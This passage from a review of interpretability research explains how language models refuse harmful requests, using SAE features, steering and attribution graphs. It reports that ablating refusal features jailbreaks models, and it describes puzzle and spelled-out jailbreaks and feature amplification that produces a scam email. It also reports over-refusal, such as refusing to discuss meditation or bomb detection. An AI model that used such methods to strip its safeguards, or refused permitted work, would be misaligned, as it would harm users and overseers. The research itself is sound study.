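| Refusal direction | 59.8% | 0.337 | 84.4% | 0.150 |
| Features by activation difference | 23.2% | 1.012 | 82.8% | 0.251 |
| Features by closeness | 57.6% | 0.321 | 84.3% | 0.215 |
| Features by attribution patching | 60.0% | 0.353 | 85.5% | 0.219 |
| Features by the combined method | 60.1% | 0.310 | 84.2% | 0.224 |

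These side effects should be judged together with the effect on refusal, since a method that picks features with no influence would leave the benchmark scores unchanged. In Gemma, the combined method changed refusal and kept the side effects small. In Llama, every feature-based method raised the loss more than removing the refusal direction did, and the combined method also lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, from 81.7% to 77.6%. Turning the selected features up made both models refuse harmless instructions.

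Yeo and colleagues chose the features on the same prompts they used for evaluation, with a separate set of 20 for each prompt. They had set the number of features and the steering strength on other data. They chose features for each prompt to find out whether a small set controls a given refusal. The experiment answers that question, but its success rate doesn't show how well a fixed set would work on new prompts.

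The method uses the refusal direction twice, to choose candidate features and to define what counts as compliance inside the model. Attribution patching needs two prompts whose tokens line up, which is hard to arrange for real requests, so Yeo and colleagues replaced the harmless run with a run on the harmful prompt with the refusal direction removed. A part of the refusal mechanism unrelated to that direction would be nearly impossible to find this way, and they acknowledge that the filter may be suboptimal. They later used the selected features to separate harm from refusal and to study jailbreaks.

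### Pruning and interactions

Searching with a fixed limit of 20 features doesn't show how many a refusal involves. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, a follow-up on the same two models, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) let the number of features vary and searched in three stages.

The first stage again starts from the refusal direction. In each layer, Prakash and colleagues selected the features closest to it and added more until ablating all of them made the model comply or they reached a limit. They left out the earliest layers, where ablation mostly produced broken text.

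The second stage prunes this pool. With the remaining candidates ablated, the procedure switches a small random group back on and measures how much the probability of "I" changes. It keeps the group if the change is large enough and discards it otherwise. The search is greedy, meaning it never revisits a decision, so its outcome can depend on the random grouping. Prakash and colleagues therefore repeated it three times and kept only features that survived every run. The first word serves as a filter here, as in attribution patching, but the final test was the HarmBench classifier's label for the whole reply.

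Across 861 harmful prompts, the pruned sets contained 110 different features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Ablating them made Llama comply with 70% of prompts and Gemma with 33%. Before ablation, Llama complied with 71 of the prompts and Gemma with 4. As a control, Prakash and colleagues ablated equal numbers of randomly chosen active features, which produced no jailbreaks in Llama and five in Gemma. General damage to the models is therefore not enough to explain the compliance.

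Ablating the features still damaged Llama's ability to predict ordinary text. On The Pile, a large collection of such text, it raised Llama's prediction loss from 2.46 to 3.35, which is roughly equivalent to choosing among 2.4 times as many plausible next tokens. Removing the refusal direction left the loss at 2.46. Ablating Gemma's features raised its loss only from 3.40 to 3.55. The Llama sets evidently include features that affect more than refusal.

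Of Llama's 110 features, 26 had labels about punctuation or programming, only 7 had labels about harm, violence or safety, and 59 fitted no group. Prakash and colleagues say the text used to generate the labels may have been unsuitable, or the features may encode general grammatical structure.

They also asked three people to assign harm categories to 70 features based on each feature's label and top passages. The majority answers were only 13.42% accurate when checked against the categories of prompts on which each feature fired. This figure exaggerates how misleading the labels are, because any activity above zero counted as firing. Of 23 randomly chosen features that fired on at least one category, 15 fired on all five.

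The third stage looks for features that matter in combination. It uses a factorization machine, a model that predicts an outcome from individual inputs and from pairs of inputs:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle\, x_i x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $w_i$ is its individual weight, and $v_i$ is a short vector learned for that feature. The dot product of two such vectors gives the weight of the pair. The machine learns one vector per feature because 2,000 features form about two million pairs, far too many to learn a separate weight for each from about a thousand prompts. Prakash and colleagues trained it to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which it did with 98% accuracy. They then added the features whose vectors were most similar to those of the pruned set.

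This expanded the sets to 556 features for Llama and 2,702 for Gemma, but compliance fell to 57% and 31%. Prakash and colleagues attribute the drop to redundant features that were in the pruned sets but not in the new ones. Ablating only the newly added features jailbroke 330 of 372 prompts in Llama (89%) but only 8 in Gemma (3%). In Gemma, ablating the pruned set switched off all the added features, but ablating the added features barely changed the pruned set, so the added features look like consequences of the ones already found. In Llama, each set influenced the other.

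For comparison, Prakash and colleagues ranked Llama's features by their weights in a linear probe. Ablating the top features worked on only 101 prompts, and they conclude that refusal features interact nonlinearly. But the comparison doesn't isolate interactions, because the factorization machine's ranking used similarity to features already known to affect refusal, while the probe's used only the weights that separated harmful from harmless prompts. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that features good at recognizing harmful prompts may not be the ones that change the reply.

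### Dormant features

Prakash and colleagues found that many features in the pruned sets, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive (had a strength of zero) on the prompts they had been selected for. When they left these features out of the ablation, the number of jailbroken prompts fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. This is surprising because setting an inactive feature to zero should change nothing.

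The features must have become active after the others were removed. Researchers had already found similar self-repair in language models and named it the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

A made-up example shows why this matters for ablation. Suppose two features promote refusal. Feature A has a strength of 4. Feature B receives an input of 3 from the harmful request, but A suppresses B by subtracting its own strength from that input. This leaves 3 − 4 = −1, so B stays off. The model refuses if the combined strength of A and B exceeds 2.

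| Ablated | Strength of A | Strength of B | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 4 | Refusal |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | Refusal |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | Refusal |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Compliance |

If feature A produces a refusal and feature B would produce it in A's absence, ablating either one alone leaves the refusal intact. Ablating one feature at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though A caused the refusal. An ablation that doesn't change the behaviour is thus only weak evidence that the feature played no part.

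Attribution patching makes different errors. It gives B a score of zero because B has a strength of zero on both the harmful and the harmless prompt. The slope for A is 1 because B is still off when A falls slightly below 4, so the method predicts that removing A will lower the total by 4, when the true drop is 1. Integrated gradients would correct the estimate for A but still give B a score of zero. An attribution graph leaves out B because it includes only active features.

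Because of redundancy, preventing a refusal can also require removing many more features than caused it. Removing A and B together stops the refusal, but B did nothing when the model originally refused. By this reasoning, most features in the pruned sets matter only once other features have been removed, so the 2,538 features in Gemma are a poor estimate of how many it normally uses to refuse.

The dormant features may not all be backups like B. In Llama, 74% of them switched on at special formatting tokens after the ablation, and about 97% of these did so at the marker that opens every input. The model processes text from left to right, so a feature that switches on at that marker can't be responding to harm in the request that follows. It may instead reflect a disturbance caused by the ablation, which later tokens pick up through attention. Yeo and colleagues excluded this position from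 their own search because its activations are abnormally large and probably uninformative.

The evidence for true backups is better in Gemma, where the dormant features switched on at a wide range of tokens and the opening marker accounted for only 16% of the activity. Prakash and colleagues also amplified these features on harmless requests. Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and with stronger steering it refused to discuss it. Llama produced broken sentences containing repeated "no"s, which are harder to interpret. Even in Gemma, these tests forced the features on at the opening marker, so the results show that the features can promote refusal but not that they normally serve as a backup for it.

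### Turning refusal up

If any of several features can produce a refusal, strengthening refusal should be easier than removing it, because one feature would be enough. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried strengthening refusal this way as a safety measure on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model.

Their search was much simpler than the others. They gave the model one plainly dangerous request and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then amplified these candidates while the model answered a sample of 250 prompts, and chose the feature that raised refusals most consistently. Activity during a refusal is only weak evidence that a feature causes it, so the choice depended mainly on the effects of amplification.

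Prakash and colleagues adapted the first part of this search to Gemma and Llama. After they ablated the features it found, Gemma complied with at most 10% of prompts and Llama with at most 7%. The models and procedures differ, but one would expect this contrast if refusal has several redundant causes.

O'Brien and colleagues held the chosen feature at a fixed strength throughout and reported results for a moderate and a strong setting. They used prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests that includes disguised ones, and an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns. For comparison, they tested a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

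| | No steering | System prompt | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success of multi-turn attack | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

A single feature found from one request therefore raised refusals across many kinds of harm, but it also made the model much less useful. At the strong setting, the model refused more than two thirds of safe prompts, and its MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The system prompt did slightly better against the multi-turn attack and barely lowered benchmark scores, but it was much less effective on single unsafe prompts.

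Amplifying a refusal feature would be expected to make a model refuse more safe prompts, but the benchmark losses are harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model refused a benchmark question. It gave more wrong answers, including in mathematics, and developed a strong preference for option C on MMLU.

One possible explanation, raised by O'Brien and colleagues, is that the feature represents refusal together with other things the model needs for ordinary tasks. Their SAE had 24,576 features, which is small by current standards, and a small SAE is more likely to merge several concepts into one feature.

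The alternative explanation is that the steering was crude. Holding a feature at a high, constant strength on every token puts the model in a state that ordinary text would rarely produce, and this may disrupt later layers whatever the feature represents. To test whether the damage was specific to safety, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy from the same SAE. The model brought up philosophy in unrelated answers and could lose even more accuracy than with the refusal feature, so the losses aren't specific to refusal. But the philosophy feature came from the same small dictionary and may also have been impure, so this control can't distinguish between the two explanations.

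The experiment also worked in Llama 3.1 8B, with similar losses in performance. Refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K accuracy from 78.9% to 60.7%. The effect is therefore less likely to be an accident of one model or one SAE, but this second result doesn't favor either explanation, because both predict it.

The way the losses grew with steering strength suggests that crude steering caused them. Moving from moderate to strong steering in Phi-3 Mini raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts by about 5 percentage points but lowered scores by about 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. Guo and colleagues likewise found that small steering steps had nearly linear effects, while the effects of steps five times a feature's maximum observed strength were usually far from the linear prediction. Reconstruction error is an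 unlikely cause in Phi-3 Mini, because O'Brien and colleagues added the SAE's error term back after steering.

The results of Yeo and colleagues also fit this explanation. Steering their 20 features in Gemma lowered its GSM8K score by only about 2 points. Their method multiplied the features' existing strengths, and refusal features are almost inactive on harmless prompts, so it barely affected the mathematics problems. O'Brien and colleagues forced their feature on even when it would normally have been off. The two studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison, but they suggest that much of the damage comes from activating refusal features on prompts where they would normally be inactive.

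O'Brien and colleagues propose steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious, which would leave most ordinary tasks unaffected under either explanation. To tell the explanations apart, one could amplify a random direction by the same amount, because any resulting losses could not come from an impure feature. If the losses were similar, the strength of the intervention would be enough to explain them.

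## From kinds of harm to a general refusal

O'Brien and colleagues forced refusals by amplifying a single feature, but this does not show what activates refusal features on an ordinary harmful request. The main proposal is that harm features activate harmful-request features, which then activate refusal features. Harm features each respond to one kind of danger, such as weapons or fraud, in any sort of text, including news reports and novels. Harmful-request features respond to many kinds of harmful request made to an assistant. Refusal features lie close to the output and promote a refusal.

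The chain would explain how a model can discuss a bombing in a history essay but refuse to give instructions for building a bomb. Both requests would activate harm features, but only the request for instructions would activate harmful-request features. If this chain is right, adding a harm feature to an innocent request should make the model refuse, and suppressing the harm features on a harmful request should weaken the refusal features.

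### Harm features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues searched the features of Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous topics and found, among others, one for developing biological weapons and one for scam emails. They also studied a refusal, estimating how much each feature contributed to the word "cannot" after "I" in a reply to a request for instructions to make an illegal drug. The largest contribution came from a general harm feature, which was active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. The estimate was for one word on one prompt, and the SAE covered only one layer, so it couldn't show which features activated the general one.

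When Templeton and colleagues amplified the scam-email feature, the model could write a scam email that its training would normally lead it to refuse. The chain doesn't obviously predict this, because if harm features promote refusal, amplifying one should make the refusal firmer. A possible explanation is that a harm feature's effect depends on where it is active. The scam-email feature would represent what the request is about when active on the user's words, but push the text toward scams when active on the model's own words. Steering that continues while the model writes would mix these effects.

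### Adding harm to harmless requests

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (2025), Lee, Breck and Arditi avoided this complication by steering only on the prompt tokens. They studied the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and started from the refusal direction, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes as necessary and sufficient for refusal. They wanted to know what makes the model's activity move along that direction.

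Let $R$ be the component of the activation along the refusal direction, measured at a middle layer on the last token before the reply. The gradient of $R$ with respect to an earlier activation $x_t$ shows which small change at token $t$ would raise $R$ fastest. A feature gets a high score if its decoder direction $d_i$ points that way, summed over the tokens of the prompt:

$$g_i = \sum_t \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_t} \cdot d_i$$

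Attribution patching would also multiply by the change in the feature's strength, so a feature that never fires would score zero. Lee and colleagues left that factor out, so a scam feature can score highly on a prompt about invoices even when it is inactive. Their method finds features that would trigger a refusal if activated, which may not be the features that cause any actual refusal.

Lee and colleagues wrote three prompts that they expected to lie near the border between compliance and refusal. Gemma answered all three normally. They then amplified some of the highest-scoring features, one at a time.

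| Request | Some high-scoring features | Example of a refusal after steering |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination | With "sexual content", the model declined to write sexually explicit material |
| A lab experiment to test the effect of a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse | With "infectious disease", it warned of a "potentially dangerous pathogen" |
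| Getting a client to pay for a service | Danger, scams, concealment | With "scams", it declined to explain how to scam people |

On the hugging prompt, the features with the most negative scores were those for social gestures, farewells and greetings, which fit an innocent reading of the request. Adding the refusal direction itself also caused refusals, but more generic ones. On the payment prompt, the model declined and then added that asking for money for a service is legitimate.

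The effect on $R$ is better evidence about the decision to refuse than the model's written justification, because Lee and colleagues measured $R$ before the model had written anything. On the hugging prompt, the three highest-scoring features raised $R$ much more than randomly chosen ones did. The justification does not establish that the model refused because it took the client for a victim. A reader who commented on the post objected that models probably decide to refuse first and write a justification afterwards. The steered feature could also have shaped the decision and the wording separately.

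Lee and colleagues used only three handmade prompts and looked for features at a single early layer, which they say they picked arbitrarily. They also suspect that the method would work less well on requests the model already refuses, because $R$ may be saturated there and respond little to small changes. Their experiment shows that harm features can start a refusal, but not whether they do so on requests that are actually harmful.

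### Suppressing harm features on harmful requests

Yeo and colleagues ran the opposite experiment with harmful questions from CatQA, a dataset with eleven categories of harm. They kept the seven categories whose questions the model refused more than 80% of the time, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. For each category, they used their combined search to find one set of features for all the prompts instead of a separate set for each.

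Some features appeared in all seven sets: 7 in Gemma-2-2B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. Yeo and colleagues treated these shared features as refusal features and the rest of each set as harm features. If $F_j$ is the set for category $j$, then

$$F_R = F_1 \cap F_2 \cap \cdots \cap F_7, \qquad F_{H,j} = F_j \setminus F_R$$

They first suppressed either the shared features or the category-specific ones, while holding the other group at its original strengths. In every category, suppressing the shared features made the models comply far more often than suppressing the specific ones did. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone had little effect.

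The chain predicts this result. If specific harm features affect the reply only by activating refusal features, they will have no effect when the refusal features are held fixed. The result therefore doesn't show that the specific features are unimportant. In Gemma they had more effect, and Yeo and colleagues suggest that some of them may influence refusal directly.

Their next experiment left the refusal features free to respond. They suppressed the harm features and measured the activity of the refusal features, $A(F_R)$, on the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, where those features are most active. The suppression rate is the share of this activity that disappears:

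$$\Delta A = \frac{A(F_R) - A(F_R \mid \text{harm features suppressed})}{A(F_R)}$$

If the activity falls from 10 to 5.2, for example, the rate is (10 − 5.2) / 10 = 0.48. A rate of 0 means no effect, and a rate of 1 means the refusal features are no longer active. For comparison, Yeo and colleagues applied the same intervention to random sets with 100 times as many features. The results are averages over the seven categories.

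| | Gemma: harm features | Gemma: random features | Llama: harm features | Llama: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression rate of refusal features | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Drop in the probability of "I" | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

This is the most direct evidence for the chain in open models. Suppressing the harm features reduces activity in the refusal features and makes the opening word of the refusal less likely. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because Yeo and colleagues set the harm features to a negative multiple of their original strength rather than to zero. Moving a feature from 4 to −4, for example, changes it twice as much as setting it to zero. The harm features therefore probably contribute less than half of the refusal features' normal activity.

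The random sets are also a weak control. Most features have zero activation on any given prompt, and multiplying zero by a negative number still gives zero, so even a very large random set may have little effect.

A more serious problem is that the search considered only features close to the refusal direction. The average cosine similarity with that direction was only slightly higher for the refusal features (0.23) than for the harm features (0.19). Pushing the harm features negative therefore subtracts some of the refusal direction from the residual stream, and this alone could weaken refusal features in later layers, whatever the harm features represent. A better control would use active features that are equally close to the refusal direction but unrelated to harm.

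### Does "shared" mean "refusal"?

In labeling features, Yeo and colleagues assume that a feature found in every category represents refusal and that any other feature represents harm. But a feature that responds to danger in general would also appear in all seven sets. One of Llama's shared features, for instance, is described as "themes related to violence and the consequences of conflict". The shared group may well include both harmful-request features and refusal features. If so, the experiment can't show whether these are separate links.

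"Specific" is an even looser term, because it covers any feature missing from at least one of the seven sets. Yeo and colleagues found that some of these features recur across categories and concern broad ideas such as violence, legal terms or consequences. They suggest the real chain may be longer, running from harm through legality and consequences to refusal. The label also depends on the cutoff. If each set holds 20 features, one that ranks in the top 20 for six categories and 21st for the seventh counts as specific, though it is almost universal.

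The positions where features fire offer some support for the distinction. The refusal features were most active on the formatting tokens after the request, and their activity dropped sharply when Yeo and colleagues left those tokens out. Harm features often matched particular words in the request; for example, a "risky behavior" feature matched "overdosing". The contrast is less clear than these results suggest, because Yeo and colleagues deliberately ignored the formatting tokens when they matched features to words, and features of both kinds can be active on those tokens.

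*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) draws a similar distinction without sparse features, using a multilingual model tested in English and several Indian languages. In the middle layers, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was nearly the same in every language, with cosine similarities of about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and those languages. The change that produced the refusal came in late layers and was at right angles to the harm direction. The model could therefore detect harm about equally well across languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others.

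In the same model, adding the harm direction at a single middle layer affected refusal words, but the effect died out before the output, which complicates the idea of a simple chain. This could mean that a representation of harm isn't enough to cause a refusal by itself. The proposed harmful-request features would fit this explanation, since they need evidence of both a danger and a request. The effect could also have died out because a single addition was too weak or in the wrong place.

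### Connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues could look for all three links in Claude 3.5 Haiku because a cross-layer transcoder provides both features and the weights between them. They started from a general harmful-request feature and followed its TWERA weights, which average the connection between two features over a large body of text. The features that fed into it often represented particular kinds of harm and were not specific to conversations with an assistant. Its outgoing weights led to refusal features in later layers.

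Lindsey and colleagues then computed attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential on prompts the model refused, and these features were strongly connected to one another in the global weights.

Two groups of features stood out. One group responded to specific dangerous concepts, such as backdoors in the context of hacking, and fired mostly on passages that resemble pretraining text. These features fed into the second group, which responded to many kinds of harmful request, typically in transcripts where a person asks an assistant for something harmful or inappropriate. This is clearer evidence for separate harm and harmful-request features than Yeo and colleagues' split, because it is based on what the features respond to and how they connect rather than on how many categories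 they appear in.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the decoder vectors of the influential features and found that they formed several loose clusters. The vectors would probably point in roughly the same direction if the model added up all evidence of harm into a single yes-or-no signal. The researchers conclude that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier. They note that this agrees with other work in which the directions that control refusal form a cone, meaning that positive mixtures of several distinct directions also control it.

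In a request to build a bomb, the weapons feature may fire on "bomb" and the harmful-request feature on a later token. Attention would carry the information between them, so the global weights would miss the connection. They may also miss features that prevent refusal.

The ranking could also include features that promote "I" at the start of any reply, even to a harmless request. The connections to harm features make this less likely for the group, but don't rule it out for individual features. Steering the features on many prompts would be a stronger test than ranking them, but Lindsey and colleagues' steering experiments on refusal used individual prompts.

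### Did fine-tuning connect the parts?

Lindsey and colleagues also trained dictionaries on pretraining text alone, and these contained very few refusal features. They hypothesize, based on suggestive evidence, that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these to general harmful-request features, which trigger refusals.

The small number of refusal features is weaker evidence than it may seem. A dictionary has a limited number of features and learns those that help it reconstruct its training data. Assistants seldom refuse requests in ordinary web text, so a dictionary trained on it is unlikely to learn many refusal features, even if the model has had them all along. The number found depends on both the model's history and the dictionary's training data, and we can't separate their effects from this result.

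Templeton and colleagues' dictionary shows that the choice of data doesn't determine every link. The dictionary was trained without any conversations in Claude's format, yet it included the general harm feature that contributed most to "cannot". So a feature covering many kinds of harm can show up in ordinary text. But Claude 3 Sonnet had already been fine-tuned, and the feature could have become general at that stage.

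Evidence from base models suggests that fine-tuning strengthens connections that already exist. In 2024 work cited by Joad and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues found that base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them. Qi and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2-7B is consistent with this. When they supplied the opening words of a refusal, the base model usually continued without giving a harmful answer, so it must have learned how refusals go during pretraining.

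Yeo and colleagues took SAEs that others had trained on the Gemma base model and trained them further on chat conversations. The original SAEs reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, and the retrained ones with 0.98. Squaring these values gives the share of the direction's squared length that lies along the reconstruction, about 74% and 96%. Most of the refusal direction can therefore be built from features learned on the base model. Fine-tuning may have added the rest, or the base model may have had it but used it too rarely for an SAE to learn.

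None of these results measures the connections before and after fine-tuning. A direct test would trace the same harmful requests in a base model and its chat version and compare the weights from harm features to harmful-request features. In the base model, these weights should be close to zero if fine-tuning builds the connections, or present but weaker if it only strengthens them. The Gemma-3 transcoders, which cover both kinds of model, should make this comparison possible.

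### Features shared across kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as those too vague to answer. If the chain ends in a general refusal mechanism, some of the same features should be active in these cases too.

Joad and colleagues counted the features shared across eleven sets of prompts in Gemma-2-9B. They scored each feature by how much more often it fired, at one token just before the reply, on refused prompts than on answered harmless ones. For each set, they kept the 1,000 highest-scoring features out of 16,384. All eleven lists shared 591 features at layer 9, 517 at layer 20 and 421 at layer 31. Eleven random lists of that length would almost certainly have none in common.

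A shared core could explain why Joad and colleagues' refusal directions look different but have similar effects. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to one kind of refusal, all of equal length and at right angles to one another. Two such directions are $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, with the shared part first. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

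This is in the middle of the typical range of 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues measured. Adding either direction adds the part they share, which would make the model refuse, and a part specific to that direction, which would affect how it refuses. When Joad and colleagues steered with the average direction of just ten refusal-associated features, refusals again rose on both harmful and harmless prompts. Random features had much weaker effects.

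The counts probably overestimate the size of the core. A list of 1,000 features is long for a single token position, so many of them may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. According to the later version of the paper, ten of the eleven sets also used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison. A feature that happened to activate weakly on that pool would be more likely to be selected in all ten.

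It is also surprising that the number of shared features fell from 591 to 421 in later layers, since convergence from many kinds of harm to one general refusal might be expected to increase sharing. Later layers also have to produce the wording of the reply, which differs between a legal warning and a request for clarification, and these differences may outweigh the convergence. Joad and colleagues would also have missed much of the earlier part of the chain, because they looked only at the token before the reply and not at the words of the request.

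The labels of the shared features are hard to reconcile with a strict division between harm and refusal. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the top features, and the labels for the most widely shared ones included harmful requests, prohibited content and disinformation. Some of these features were labeled as harm-related on one dataset and as related to the model's limited abilities on another. If the same feature is active both when a request is dangerous and when the model simply can't fulfill it, the feature may represent the coming refusal more than the reason for it.

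*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) finds a similar gap between labels and effects in the same model. It splits the refusal direction into a component for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself. Of the 15 most active features in the harm component, only 3 had labels directly about harm. The other labels concerned subjects such as biology procedures and security credentials, or general features of conversation. Yet ablating features from one component mainly affected its own kind of prompt and left the other kind near baseline.

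## Single refusals traced from request to first word

Averages over many prompts show only that harm features tend to feed harmful-request features. An attribution graph can show whether they did so in a particular refusal. Lindsey and colleagues traced two refusals of harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of short research notes, adds a third. All three graphs trace back from the "I" that opens the reply. These refusals are not a random sample, because Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and wrote up the successes.

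### A danger that no single word names

One request was for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude declines because the two react to form a toxic gas. It will write an advertisement for either product alone, so the refusal depends on the model connecting the two.

The graph begins with features for words such as "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia", and features for the human/assistant chat format. The word features feed features for the dangers of mixing household cleaners, which are the first in the graph to represent harm. The path then continues through harmful-request features and features for an assistant that should refuse to features that promote "I" as the first word of a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues drew these last three groups as separate steps but say the boundaries between them are fuzzy in practice.

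This matches the proposed chain from harm to refusal and extends it slightly, because the harm features fire even though no word in the request names a danger. Lindsey and colleagues call the step from the products to danger a simple inference, but warnings about this pair are common, so the model may have memorized that the two words together mean danger. A pair that rarely appears together in text would be a harder test.

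The graph also contains features for an assistant warning the user about a danger, but the chat-format and refusal features inhibit them. A warning would be a reasonable reply to someone who may not know about the gas. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning pushed the model so strongly toward its standard apology that it suppresses this more useful response. The graph doesn't show where the inhibition came from, but tracing the same request at several stages of training could help find out.

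Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by ablating key nodes in the original model and generating a reply from the most likely token at each step. The ablations circumvented the refusal, so the nodes matter in Claude itself, not only in the replacement model. The result is weaker evidence about the order of the steps, because removing any necessary part of a mechanism can stop it from working.

### The plain request for a weapon

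Lindsey and colleagues also traced Claude's response to a direct question about how to make a bomb, mainly as a baseline for studying jailbreaks. Claude replied that it doesn't provide instructions for weapons, and suggested a counselor if the user was struggling with thoughts of violence.

In the graph, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which in turn activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those features, together with features for requests and for the chat format, activate a cluster of harmful-request and refusal features, which promotes "I" as the first word of the response.

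As with the cleaning products, the path depends on a combination, here of a noun and a verb. In a comparison from Anthropic's notes, researchers asked Claude how to detect a bomb, and it gave ordinary safety advice, such as leaving the area and calling the emergency services. Features for the word "bomb" are therefore not enough to cause a refusal. The comparison doesn't test the "making a bomb" features directly, because changing the verb also changes much else in the model. A more direct test used a jailbreak that hides the word "bomb" in a puzzle. Artificially activating one of the "making a bomb" features during this jailbreak could make the model refuse at once.

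### The same request with the word spelled out

The third request was to join the letters "B O M B" and explain how to make one. Claude refused. Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey, who wrote the note, chose this prompt as a midpoint between the plain question and the puzzle jailbreak, which partly succeeds. They expected to find the usual reason for refusing, but weaker.

In the graph, the model joined the letters into "bomb", which activated features for bombs and weapons, and these activated harmful-request and refusal features. Chen and Lindsey found no features that seemed specific to making a bomb. The features for "bomb" mostly fed the harmful-request features directly, and the word "make" had only a weak effect, on one of the earliest harmful-request features.

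The refusal was puzzling because Claude normally answers harmless questions about bombs. One of the bomb features promoted several harmful-request features. But it fires more strongly on the plain question about detecting a bomb, which Claude answers, so it can't explain the refusal by itself.

The graph still led to a testable prediction. If the word "make" hardly matters, replacing it with "detect" should not change the outcome. Claude refused the harmless version too, saying that it doesn't give advice about creating explosives, although the request was about detecting them. Chen and Lindsey then asked how to detect a bomb without the puzzle, writing the word "bomb" openly, and Claude refused again. When they hid the word in the puzzle instead, Claude answered the detection question in full.

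| How the prompt gives the word "bomb" | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | Refusal | Answer |
| Spelled out in spaced letters | Refusal | Refusal |
| Hidden in a puzzle | Partial answer, then refusal | Answer |

Spelling the word out, which was meant to disguise it, made the model more likely to refuse. Chen and Lindsey say they confirmed this with further experiments that looked only at the model's replies, though they give no refusal rates. The model refused both their plain and spelled-out requests for instructions, so comparing the replies would not have shown that the reasons were different.

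This result supports the method more strongly than most steering experiments do, because the graph led to a prediction that the researchers had not expected. They could check it by changing one word of the prompt, without pushing the model into an unnatural state. The evidence is limited to one model and a handful of prompts, and Anthropic asks readers to treat its notes like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

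### Why the refusal named the wrong request

Claude mistakenly mentioned creating explosives when the user had asked about detecting them. Chen and Lindsey made another graph for the word "creating", which showed that it came from the bomb concept combined with features for an assistant refusing something. The reply already began "I do not provide", so the sentence needed something Claude would refuse to provide, and making bombs fit regardless of what the user had asked.

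They tested this explanation by suppressing the bomb concept and the refusal features separately, and both results fit it. With the bomb concept suppressed, the features that promote words like "making" fell to 1% of their original activity. Claude then declined to identify or detect specific people or groups, which it also normally refuses to do but is unrelated to bombs. With the refusal features suppressed, the features that promote words like "making" became inactive, and the sentence continued with "bomb detection", which describes the request accurately but is not something Claude normally refuses to discuss.

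The stated reason for a refusal can therefore come from the refusal's opening words, a possibility that Lee and colleagues' steering experiments had left open. Here the stated reason is plainly wrong about the request, and the graph plausibly explains how the model arrived at it.

A graph of the first word therefore explains only part of a refusal. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a later study of how models respond to suicidal thoughts, covers more of the reply by building graphs for several words of each response and merging them into one.

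### Where the trace ended

None of this explains why Claude refused the spelled-out request. Chen and Lindsey traced the early harmful-request features back mostly to error nodes, so the dictionary doesn't capture most of what activated those features.

Chen and Lindsey speculate that spaced-out letters resemble jailbreaks that Claude learned to refuse during training. If so, one might expect a feature for disguised text that feeds the harmful-request features, but they found no such feature. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the feature could be hidden in the error nodes.

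One could test the idea without a better dictionary by spelling out harmless words, such as "cake", and measuring whether the harmful-request features become more active. If they do, the model treats the spelling itself as suspicious. If they don't, the cause must involve the combination of spaced letters and a dangerous word.

### Features that look narrower than they are

The surprising absence of bomb-making features in the spelled-out case depends on how the researchers labeled the features. Readers could find several features in the published graph whose example texts were all about making bombs. Anthropic had labeled these features more broadly, using example texts from an internal dataset. The public examples came from an open dataset that turned out to be too narrow.

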